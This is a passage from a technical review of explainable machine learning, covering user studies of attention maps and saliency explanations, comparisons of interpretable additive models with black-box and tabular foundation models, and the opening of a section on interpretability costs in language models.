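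Human data also seem to help most when a model has little other data to learn from. ClickMe maps added 4.6 points to a network trained from scratch on a fairly small dataset. The small lead from flexible gaze guidance disappeared after reinforcement learning on about 117,000 further questions. Fel and colleagues' transformer may be an exception, since it improved after training on all of ImageNet.

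A developer who wants to know which case applies needs a control trained on shuffled human data under the same rules as the version trained on real data, because shuffling made no difference to accuracy under strict imitation but lowered it by almost two points under flexible guidance. It also helps to record accuracy on the training data, since the large drop there was an early sign that HINT worked by weakening patterns the model had already learned. An occlusion test can then show whether real human data made the model depend more on the regions people chose. If it didn't, the model has learned to highlight the right evidence without using it to make predictions.

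## Checking whether the explanations help people

An attention map can pass an occlusion test and still not help the person looking at it. Only experiments with users can show whether human-like attention makes a model easier to check and makes users' trust in it better justified. Many researchers instead measure something simpler, such as whether users like the explanation, and treat the result as evidence of both benefits.

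### Four outcomes to measure

An explanation directly improves users' decisions when it helps them rely on the model more selectively, following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Users may also like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, or get better at predicting what the model will do, but none of these effects directly improves their decisions.

Whether people like an explanation is the easiest thing to measure, because researchers can ask for ratings. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they compared. One complained that a map showed where the AI was looking but not whether it was confident. People who see no explanation have nothing to rate, so the comparison group should see an uninformative one,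 such as a map from a different image. If they rate it just as highly, the ratings don't depend on what the map shows.

To measure how explanations affect trust, researchers can ask the same questions of a group that sees only the model's answers. They should also include a second, less accurate model. If an explanation raises trust in both models equally, it hasn't helped people tell which model is more accurate.

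To test whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs, researchers show participants some of its outputs, with or without explanations, and then ask them to predict its outputs on new inputs. The test should leave out the explanations, since a map that highlights the dog in a photo partly reveals the answer "dog". It should also include many inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who always predicts the correct answer will score 90% without having learned anything about the model.

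To measure reliance, researchers should have participants answer alone, then show them the model's advice and ask for a final answer. They can then count separately how often participants follow correct and incorrect advice.

A comparison group matters even when the chance level seems obvious. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated a common test in which people see images that strongly or weakly activate a unit in a network, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing. ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable in the original test, with a score of 83% to the transformer's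 80%, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose users make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is wrong in 20 of them. Without an explanation, they follow the model 90% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. The developer then adds convincing attention maps, and these rates rise to 95% and 80%. Users who reject the model's answer give the opposite one, which is right whenever the model is wrong.

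| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 16 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Users now follow the model in 92 cases instead of 80, and would probably report more trust in it. They gain four correct decisions by accepting more good advice but lose eight by accepting more bad advice. The joint accuracy of users and model is 80%, the same as the model's alone, so the users' involvement doesn't improve accuracy.

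The result depends on how often the model is wrong. If it made five errors in 100 cases, the same change in behaviour would raise joint accuracy from 88.5% to 91.25%. An explanation that would help in ordinary use can therefore look harmful in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers calculate joint accuracy for the error rate they expect.

### Heatmaps and users' predictions

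In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) randomly assigned 180 people with no background in computer vision to nine groups. All of them saw bird photos with the labels given by VGG-16, a convolutional network. One group saw nothing else. Five groups also saw heatmaps, made with a different method for each group, including Grad-CAM and LIME. The other three also saw explanations based on concepts such as stripes, or on what would have to differ for the network to choose another label.

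Akula and Zhu measured trust by how well people predicted the network's successes and failures. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct classifications that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the participant expected. Someone who expected the network to always be right would score 100% on the first and zero on the second. Their "reliance" measure is proportional to the sum of the two, so it doesn't measure whether anyone followed the network's advice.

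The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in trust or reliance, while two of the three other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. The heatmaps' average usefulness ratings were between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. In another test, participants rated the reliability of three networks of different quality based on images that all three had classified correctly. Heatmaps did not help them tell the better networks from the worse ones.

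The paper's title overstates its findings, because VGG-16 has no attention weights and all five heatmaps were feature-importance maps. Some such maps do help people. In *CX-ToM*, a similar experiment with 12 non-experts per group, participants studied VGG-16's labels for 25 images and then predicted its labels for eight new ones. Justified trust was 21.4% without explanations, 29.2% with Grad-CAM and 46.1% with LIME, close to the 50.9% for explanations of what would change the label. (The researchers' own method reached 72.1%, but they had removed noisy examples from it by hand.) Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted the network's labels slightly better than those who saw no explanation, but rated their trust in it lower, so trust ratings alone would not have shown the improvement.

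### Adjusting the map to look human

None of those heatmaps had been designed to resemble human attention. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) with a method called HAG-XAI, which changes how the heatmap is computed but leaves the model unchanged. It starts from the same features and gradients as Grad-CAM. Eight numbers control how much the positive and negative values count and how much to blur the map. Training sets these numbers to make the maps as similar as possible to human gaze.

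The image classification experiment used 144 photos and the gaze of people who either named the object or explained why a label fitted it. For object detection, 49 people searched driving scenes for vehicles, and 27 people searched a second set of scenes that served as the test. The 2024 journal version of the paper also reports effects on user trust. For image classification, HAG-XAI raised human agreement and user trust but made the maps less faithful. For object detection, it improved human agreement, user trust and faithfulness.

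The difference probably comes from how well human gaze matches what each kind of model uses. Liu and colleagues treated the gaze maps as explanations and ran deletion tests on them. For the classifiers, gaze was less faithful than Grad-CAM, so making a map more like gaze moved it away from the features the classifier used. For the detectors, gaze was usually more faithful than the existing maps, even though the participants knew nothing about the detectors. The existing maps were noisy, and people and detectors both have to find the vehicles. On photos of many other kinds of objects, the trained method had a deletion score of 0.756 (higher is better), compared with 0.521 for FullGrad-CAM, the team's earlier method, and 0.741 for ordinary Grad-CAM, so the improvement over the best alternative was small.

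The image classification result shows the central risk in the argument for human-like attention. The classifiers were identical and made the same errors with either map, but users trusted them more with the map that less accurately showed what the classifiers used. A developer who chose between the maps by human agreement or user trust would have picked the less faithful one. If a classifier relied on the background, as the wolf and husky classifier relied on snow, a map adjusted to look like human attention could hide the reliance that should have made users suspicious.

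HAG-XAI reduced faithfulness only slightly, and a method with eight adjustable numbers can do little to obscure what the model relies on. Training a whole network to have human-like attention involves adjusting millions of numbers. Earlier experiments with text classifiers showed that such a network can keep relying on a cue that its attention map no longer highlights.

Even for object detection, the extra trust helps only if users had trusted the detectors too little before or if it applies mainly to correct detections, because the detectors' performance hadn't changed.

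In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well people understood one of the same types of detector, using maps from a version of FullGrad-CAM instead of HAG-XAI. During training, 68 participants saw the detector's correct detections, misses and false alarms in 32 driving scenes, and one group also saw the maps. Afterwards, both groups were better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output, but the maps made no difference to either. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find or miss, and maps of this kind typically highlight nothing on a missed vehicle.

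Qi and colleagues' explanation is that people already looked at the features that mattered to the detector, so they could work out its behaviour from its outputs alone. This points to a more general limit on human-like maps. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* reports that people assume by default that an AI judges as they do. A map that resembles their own attention confirms what they already believed, but a faithful map that differs from it can correct them.

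### Are more human-like models easier to understand?

A model can also resemble people in which images it treats as similar. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, asked whether this makes its internal features easier for people to predict. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into thousands of separate features, to study six vision transformers. For each feature they tested, participants saw a synthetic image and several photos that strongly activated it, along with heatmaps of where it appeared in the photos. They then clicked where they expected to find it in a new photo.

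The table gives results from 228 people. Chance is 50% in the first column. The similarity columns give each model's agreement with people on comparisons among three images. Fine-grained comparisons depend on small visual differences, and coarse ones on what kind of thing each image shows.

| Model | Locating features | Fine-grained similarity | Coarse similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86% | 83.9% | 50.6% |
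| ViT-S | 80.3% | 85.2% | 47.5% |
| DINOv3 | 80% | 87.8% | 43.3% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 83.5% | 50.7% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 85.1% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 86.8% | 41.9% |

Fine-grained similarity did not predict how well people located the features (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). Coarse similarity correlated more strongly (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), which suggests that people find features more predictable when a model groups things by meaning as they do. With only six models, though, one unusual model could change either result. The fine-grained scores also lie within 4.3 points of each other, so they could hardly explain a 15-point difference.

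A second experiment suggests that fine-grained similarity can matter after all. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre compared DINOv2 with a version tuned on people's fine-grained similarity judgments. The tuned version's agreement with those judgments was 95.5%, far higher than that of any model in the table. People's scores for locating the model's features rose from 71.2% to 86.8% with tuning, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84% to 77%. This is the best evidence here that making a model more human-like can make it easier to understand, though the loss of accuracy is substantial. The tuned features also covered smaller areas, which may be what made them easier to locate. A version tuned on shuffled judgments would have helped to settle this.

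*Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports the same clicking scores for the six models and adds a task in which people described each feature in words and rated their confidence. Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they located worst and agreed on least. So people's confidence that they understand a model needs checking against what they can predict. Locating a feature is also only part of understanding a model, because it doesn't require predicting the model's answers or mistakes.

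### Explanations and reliance in fact-checking

The most informative recent study of reliance used written explanations instead of attention maps. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, along with a language model's verdict on each claim and how certain the model was. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and certainty restated as a sentence. Everyone could open two documents the model had used as evidence. Participants then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

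| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Helpfulness rating (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Share who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People found both kinds of explanation more helpful than the restated verdict, but their reliance on the verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups. An explanation should widen the gap between people's use of correct verdicts and their use of wrong ones. That gap was 37 points without an explanation, 37 with the verdict explained and 39 with the uncertainty explained.

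The explanations reduced how much evidence people opened. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily make people accept more wrong advice when the evidence is available. That fits the data, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that having it kept people from accepting wrong advice. It also can't show how accurate people would have been in the end, because a response of "do more research" isn't a final answer.

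Warren and colleagues' findings on trust are hard to use. Across all participants, those who trusted the model more tended to follow it more (r = 0.43), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative. Both results could be true only if the groups differed a lot in average trust and reliance, and the study found no such differences, so at least one of the correlations probably has the wrong sign.

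The study is also a chapter of Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis on highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning. Sun treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility, and argues that no single form of explanation or measure is enough for every task. In the fact-checking study, participants said they used the evidence in 68% of decisions and the explanation in 52%. An attention map may therefore be more useful for directing people to passages they can read than for explaining how the model reasoned.

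### Sorting predictions and correcting attention

The evidence better supports a more modest use of human agreement, helping developers decide which predictions to inspect. Shared Interest, which Morrison and colleagues applied to image classifiers, sorts predictions by how the model's map overlaps with what people marked and by whether the model was right.

Suppose people marked ten image patches. If the map highlights only five of them, the model may need only part of the evidence people would use. If it highlights all ten and another ten around them, the model may also be using the context. A developer looking for shortcuts can start with correct predictions whose maps barely overlap with the marked region, such as horse photos where the map highlights the source tag. Sorting the predictions with at least two extraction methods is worthwhile because the overlap can depend heavily on the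 method.

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) sorted predictions in a similar way to correct a model. The model, a ResNet-50, classified people in photos as men or women, but its maps sometimes highlighted a bicycle or a horse instead of the person. An annotator went through 750 predictions and, for the 295 that were wrong or had an unreasonable map, drew the region the model should have used. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels and the drawings. The table compares it with a model fine-tuned on the labels alone. The comparison uses 750 new photos, and the majority vote of three people determined whether each map was reasonable.

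| | Labels only | Labels and drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
| Correct, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

The share of reasonable maps rose from 45% to 82%, and accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.9%. This took one annotator and fewer than 300 drawings. Gao and colleagues found larger gains in accuracy when the model had few training images. A developer who notices that a model is using the wrong part of the picture could try this method with little effort.

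But the maps became much less useful for catching errors. Suppose a user double-checks every prediction with an unreasonable map and accepts the rest. With the first model, the user would check 411 predictions and catch 101 of the 134 errors (75%). With the corrected model, the user would check 138 predictions and catch 34 of the 128 errors (27%). The error rate among accepted predictions would rise from 9.7% to 15.4%.

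The corrected model made almost as many mistakes as before, and most of them now came with a sensible-looking map. None of the measures in this comparison tested whether the model had come to depend on the regions the annotator drew. Even if it had, users would need another warning sign, such as the model's confidence, and researchers would need to test again whether users notice when the model is wrong.

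## Comparing interpretable models with black boxes on tabular data

Attention maps are used to explain networks that people can't follow directly. A developer can avoid that problem by using an interpretable model from the start, if it predicts well enough. The best evidence on whether interpretable models do so comes from tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. The accuracy a network loses by imitating human gaze is a separate matter, because the network remains a black box.

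Many people expect a trade-off between how accurate a model is and how easy it is to understand. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but DARPA didn't base the chart on data, and the axes have no units.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses that chart to illustrate what she calls the myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that neural networks and boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules when the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful.

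Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS found three rules that make similar errors at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS chooses the list that minimises

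share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

The example shows that courts could replace COMPAS with something much simpler, but it is weak evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is better evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model that needed no separate explanation predicted just as well and won a prize.

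Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent a black box. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race because the linear model it built to explain COMPAS's scores depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model can reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never uses it. Heatmaps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photo of a husky, the heatmap explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one explaining "transverse flute".

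An explanation of a black box can leave things out and still be right about what it includes, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Rudin therefore goes too far when she argues that such explanations "must be wrong" on the grounds that a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. But she is right about the practical problem that a user who knows an explanation matches the model 90% of the time still can't tell whether it matches in a particular case.

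### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models, based on what she calls the Rashomon set. This is the set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best:

R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, such as its error rate, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose boosted trees have the lowest error rate on a dataset, 20.0%, and ε is one percentage point. A neural network at 20.3% and an additive model at 20.7% are both in the set, but a rule list at 23% is not.

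Because data are finite, many quite different models often fit them about equally well, so the set can be large. A larger set is more likely to include a simple model. If one model in 1,000 were simple and the set were a random draw of 100 models, the chance of it including at least one simple one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 5,000 models, it would be over 99%.

But a large set of accurate models is not guaranteed to include an interpretable one, because accurate models are not random draws. Suppose a label is positive exactly when two yes-or-no features differ. Countless neural networks with different weights can learn this rule perfectly, but an additive model can get at most three of the four combinations right. The set is therefore enormous but, for a small tolerance, contains no additive model. It does contain a two-line rule list, so whether it includes an interpretable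 model also depends on which kinds of model count as interpretable.

The argument is weaker for large datasets, because fewer models perform about equally well on them. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard. Rudin hedges accordingly, writing that a large set of equally good models "probably" contains simpler functions and that she suspects such large sets are common. Her evidence is that different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which a developer can check.

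### How an additive model predicts

The interpretable models that do best in these comparisons are often generalized additive models (GAMs). Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, write the prediction as a sum with one term per feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Each g is a curve that the model learns from data. In linear regression these would all be straight lines. For a yes-or-no outcome the sum, plus a constant, is a score s, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Here is an invented model of whether a borrower will default:

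| Feature | Borrower's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Age | 25 | +0.3 |
| Debt as a share of income | 60% | +1.1 |
| Late payments | 3 | +0.8 |
| Total | | +0.2 |

A score of 0.2 gives a 55% probability of default. If the debt curve is +0.2 at a debt of 30%, reducing the debt to 30% would lower the score to −0.7 and the probability to 33%.

A person can read this model because it consists only of the curves and the constant. Each curve fits on one chart, and the model computes its prediction directly from the contributions in the table, so no separate method has to estimate them. In the hospital model that learned to treat asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk, the fault would have appeared as a negative contribution next to "asthma".

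The additive form is also the model's main limitation. If late payments matter more for people with large debts, two separate curves can't represent that. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a popular modern version, build their curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for selected pairs of features, which people can read as heatmaps. The model becomes harder to read with hundreds of features. When two features carry nearly the same information, the model can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily, so neither curve can be taken as showing a causal effect.

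### Comparisons with standard black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. This took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and dataset, so poor tuning doesn't explain the differences in performance. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

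That is good evidence against the claim that an accurate model has to be a black box. But it doesn't rule out a small average loss in performance, which matters in some applications. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* found that GAMs had an AUC 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points lower than black boxes when predicting deaths and lengths of stay in intensive care.

Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets. The papers reported that the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM was better on 19% and the two were equal on 9%, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features. When Doohan and colleagues compared the reported scores directly, neither kind of model consistently scored better.

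The networks in this review were weak baselines. Where papers gave enough detail, the median network had only 21 parameters outside the input layer, and 70% of those with a known depth had a single hidden layer. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven features. The review is useful evidence of what practitioners have compared, but few of these networks could have been the best black box for their task.

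The performance gap between interpretable models and black boxes is easier to see against stronger competitors. *TabArena (2025)*, a continually updated benchmark, rates models with the Elo system from chess, treating each dataset as a match. If one model is d points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). In the 2025 results, with tuning and ensembling (combining several versions of a model) for every method, the EBM scored 1,292, while CatBoost and LightGBM, two leading versions of boosted trees, scored 1,489 and 1,532. With a 240-point lead, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets.

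*TabArena* also reports the size of the differences in error, which Elo doesn't measure. On average, the best method on each dataset had 14.4% lower error than the EBM and 8.3% lower error than LightGBM. The EBM therefore usually loses, but often by an amount that some users could accept.

An EBM is still a sensible first choice among interpretable models, at least for predicting quantities. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, dominated on regression tasks.

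### Do people understand the simpler models better?

All of these comparisons assume that the interpretable model is easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption and measured accuracy. They trained two types of interpretable model and two types of black box to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to estimate house prices in King County, Washington. Participants predicted the model's output for a student or house, or were shown the output and picked the feature that had mattered most. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confused they were.

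Participants understood the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models, with no statistically significant difference. The best scores on both tasks came from participants who worked with black boxes, some with SHAP explanations and some without. Participants who saw a decision tree diagram often chose the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

The two kinds of model performed similarly on general measures of accuracy. The black boxes did better only on precision among the top 25%, meaning the share of students who really were at risk among the quarter that the model ranked as highest-risk. Bell and colleagues treat this as a context-specific exception, but a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students should care more about this measure than about overall accuracy. Their results therefore support a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability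 somewhat more than their summary suggests.

The study found no significant difference in how well people understood the two kinds of model, but this doesn't show that the models are equally easy to understand. Guessing a model's output is also different from knowing how the model computes it. An auditor looking for a fault like the asthma rule needs to know how, and a GAM's curves have an advantage there that neither task measured. For a caseworker who only needs to anticipate the model's output, this study gives little reason to accept a less accurate model.

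### Tabular foundation models raise the standard

The best black boxes have improved a great deal since then. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table's labelled and unlabelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports TabArena standings in which the top 14 of 99 methods are all models of this kind. Kumo-Tabular leads with an Elo of 1,957, compared with 1,410 for tuned and ensembled LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) lists 109 entries, and a newer version of LimiX-2 has taken first place. These ratings come from a different pool of models than the 2025 ratings, so the EBM's old score can't be compared directly with them. *TabAbax* also lists 41 methods on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark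 with 142 datasets. The only conventional interpretable methods there are linear models, which rank near the bottom.

This changes the argument from the Rashomon set, because the set depends on the best available model. In the earlier example, if a foundation model reached an error rate of 17%, the additive model at 20.7% would no longer be within one point of the best, and choosing it would mean giving up more accuracy than before. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, which Rudin co-wrote, described most algorithms as about equally accurate on tabular data. The current leaderboards contradict that, at least for benchmark datasets that nobody cleans or revises after seeing the results.

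### KernelICL: predictions from similar cases

Two groups have responded by building interpretable predictions on top of a foundation model. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last part of a model called TabICL. Their version, KernelICL, gives every training row a weight according to its similarity to the new case and predicts the weighted average of the rows' labels:

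prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third had the disease, the predicted probability is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Attention computes the same kind of weighted sum, but with word vectors instead of labels. Unlike a word vector, a label contains no information from its neighbours, so each weight is exactly how much that patient's label counted in the average.

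On 55 two-class datasets, the main version of KernelICL was 82.87% accurate. A matched model with the same additional training but an opaque final part reached 82.91%, and the full TabICL ensemble reached 83.33%. Miftachov and colleagues conclude that the interpretable form reduces accuracy by a negligible amount.

Whether anyone could inspect those predictions is another matter. They measure how spread out the weights are with perplexity, which gives the effective number of rows behind a prediction:

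perplexity = exp(−Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ)

This number is 2.8 for the three patients. For the version with 82.87% accuracy, it averaged 29% of the training rows, or about 2,900 rows in a table of 10,000. A doctor could check a prediction that uses only the five nearest rows, but the version that does this had an accuracy of 81.28%. That is about 1.6 percentage points below the matched opaque model, compared with a gap of 0.04 points for the 82.87% version.

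The similarity measure is still a black box. A transformer turns each row into 512 numbers, taking the rest of the table into account, and KernelICL compares rows by those numbers. A doctor can see which past patients determined a prediction but not why they count as similar. In a diabetes dataset, Miftachov and colleagues found that the selected neighbours were especially close in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. That is reassuring, but it does not explain how the model chose them.

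### TICL3: a linear rule for each case

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, explain predictions by features instead of past cases. Their method, TICL3, works in four steps:

1. TabICLv2, a newer version of TabICL, predicts every training row without seeing that row's label.
2. TICL3 fits one linear model to those predictions for the whole dataset.
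3. For a new case, it finds the 400 training rows that TabICLv2 represents most similarly and fits a second linear model to the errors the first one makes on them.
4. It adds the two sets of coefficients together and uses the result to predict.

Suppose the shared model adds 0.10 to the score for each unit of debt and the local one adds another 0.05. For a borrower whose debt is two units above average, debt contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.30.

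Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL3 in 386 evaluations across four collections of classification datasets. On average, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 evaluations (69%). The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the average gap over all 386 evaluations.

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) | Points behind TabICLv2 |
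|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | – |
| TICL3 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 1.1 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 2.4 |
| KernelICL | 82.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 8.5 |

This is also the most recent broad test of EBMs. On average, they were 1.1 points behind CatBoost. They almost matched it on two of the four collections but were clearly behind on TALENT. On 119 regression datasets, their error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's. KernelICL did worse in this test than in its own paper, possibly because Eisenberg and colleagues used fixed settings instead of tuning it for each dataset.

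They capped every training set at 1,600 rows, so the results are weak evidence about large tables. TabICLv2 is also no longer the best black box. In Cheng and colleagues' TabArena standings, it is 396 Elo points behind Kumo-Tabular, so Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about nine datasets in ten. The 1.1 points are therefore the performance lost relative to TICL3's own foundation model, and the loss relative to the current best black box is probably larger.

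TICL3's feature contributions add up exactly to the linear score, but they don't show how the foundation model chose the 400 rows or how each feature affected that choice. A feature with a coefficient of zero may still have influenced the prediction by changing which rows TICL3 used. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the local correction, which depends on this selection, raised accuracy to 89.9%. Each case also gets its own coefficients, so an auditor can't approve a single set of curves in advance, as they could with a GAM.

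An experiment by Eisenberg and colleagues complicates Rudin's advice. They made four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each label, then checked how well each method identified those features. TICL3's average F1 was 0.54, better than the EBM's 0.46. LIME, a post-hoc method applied to TabICLv2, scored 0.71, and three other post-hoc methods also beat TICL3. A biologist looking for risk genes may therefore learn more from a post-hoc explanation of a strong model than from the exact coefficients of a simpler one. TICL3's coefficients still have an advantage when someone has to justify a decision, because they produced the model's score.

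### Measuring the cost on one's own data

Average results can't tell a hospital or bank what interpretability would cost on its own data. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A developer can measure this as follows:

1. Choose the metric and the largest acceptable loss before training anything. If staff can act on only a quarter of the cases, use precision among the top quarter.
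2. Split the data to match how people will use the model. If it will predict next year's cases, test it on later cases than it trained on.
3. Choose strong candidates of both kinds, such as an EBM and a rule list against tuned boosted trees and a current foundation model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models (2020)* recommends starting with the simplest models and using GAMs as a middle step.
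4. Tune every candidate using only the training part of each split, with similar effort. *Position (2026)* describes TabArena's version of this, nested cross-validation, which it repeats to reduce the effect of chance.
5. Repeat the whole comparison on new splits with new random seeds, and record the difference between the two best models each time.

The repetition matters because a single test can be very noisy. On the diabetes dataset, KernelICL with five neighbours was 75.3% accurate and an ordinary nearest-neighbour method was 68.8% accurate, a difference of only ten of the 154 test patients.

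Suppose ten random splits, each with 80% of the data for training, give the black box these leads in percentage points: 1.2, 0.4, 0.9, −0.3, 1.1, 0.6, 1.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation s is 0.52. The usual standard error, s/√10, is 0.17, but this is too small because the splits share most of their training data. A common correction adds the ratio of test to training data:

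standard error = s × √(1/10 + 20/80) = 0.31

The 95% interval then runs from about 0 to 1.4 points. If the largest acceptable loss is two points, the developer can use the interpretable model, but if it is one point, the developer needs more data because the interval includes larger losses. Retraining the black box several times on the same split with different seeds also helps. If its score varies by half a point, a lead of 0.3 points on that split is very weak evidence that the black box is better.

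Before a developer chooses between the two models, someone who knows the subject should read the interpretable one and look for faults in the data. When Rudin and others predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. If a fault is found, the developer should correct it and run both models again, because the black box may also benefit.

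## Measuring what interpretability costs in language models

A developer working with a table of patient data can train an interpretable model and a black box and compare their accuracy directly. This is much harder for language models because nobody has trained an interpretable one close to the size of the best black boxes. Researchers instead train smaller models with and without an interpretability constraint and estimate how much the constraint would reduce performance at a larger scale. Two recent attempts reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they held different factors fixed and defined "interpretable" differently.

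### Choosing what to hold fixed

These studies usually measure capability by the model's loss on new text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. For a fair comparison, researchers train the same design on the same data several times and change only how strict the constraint is. Each model is then a point on a chart of loss against interpretability. A model is on the frontier if every model that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

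This invented example compares three models trained with equal compute. It measures interpretability by the number of connections a person would have to follow to understand a simple behaviour.

| Constraint | Loss | Connections to follow | Compute needed for a loss of 2.00 |
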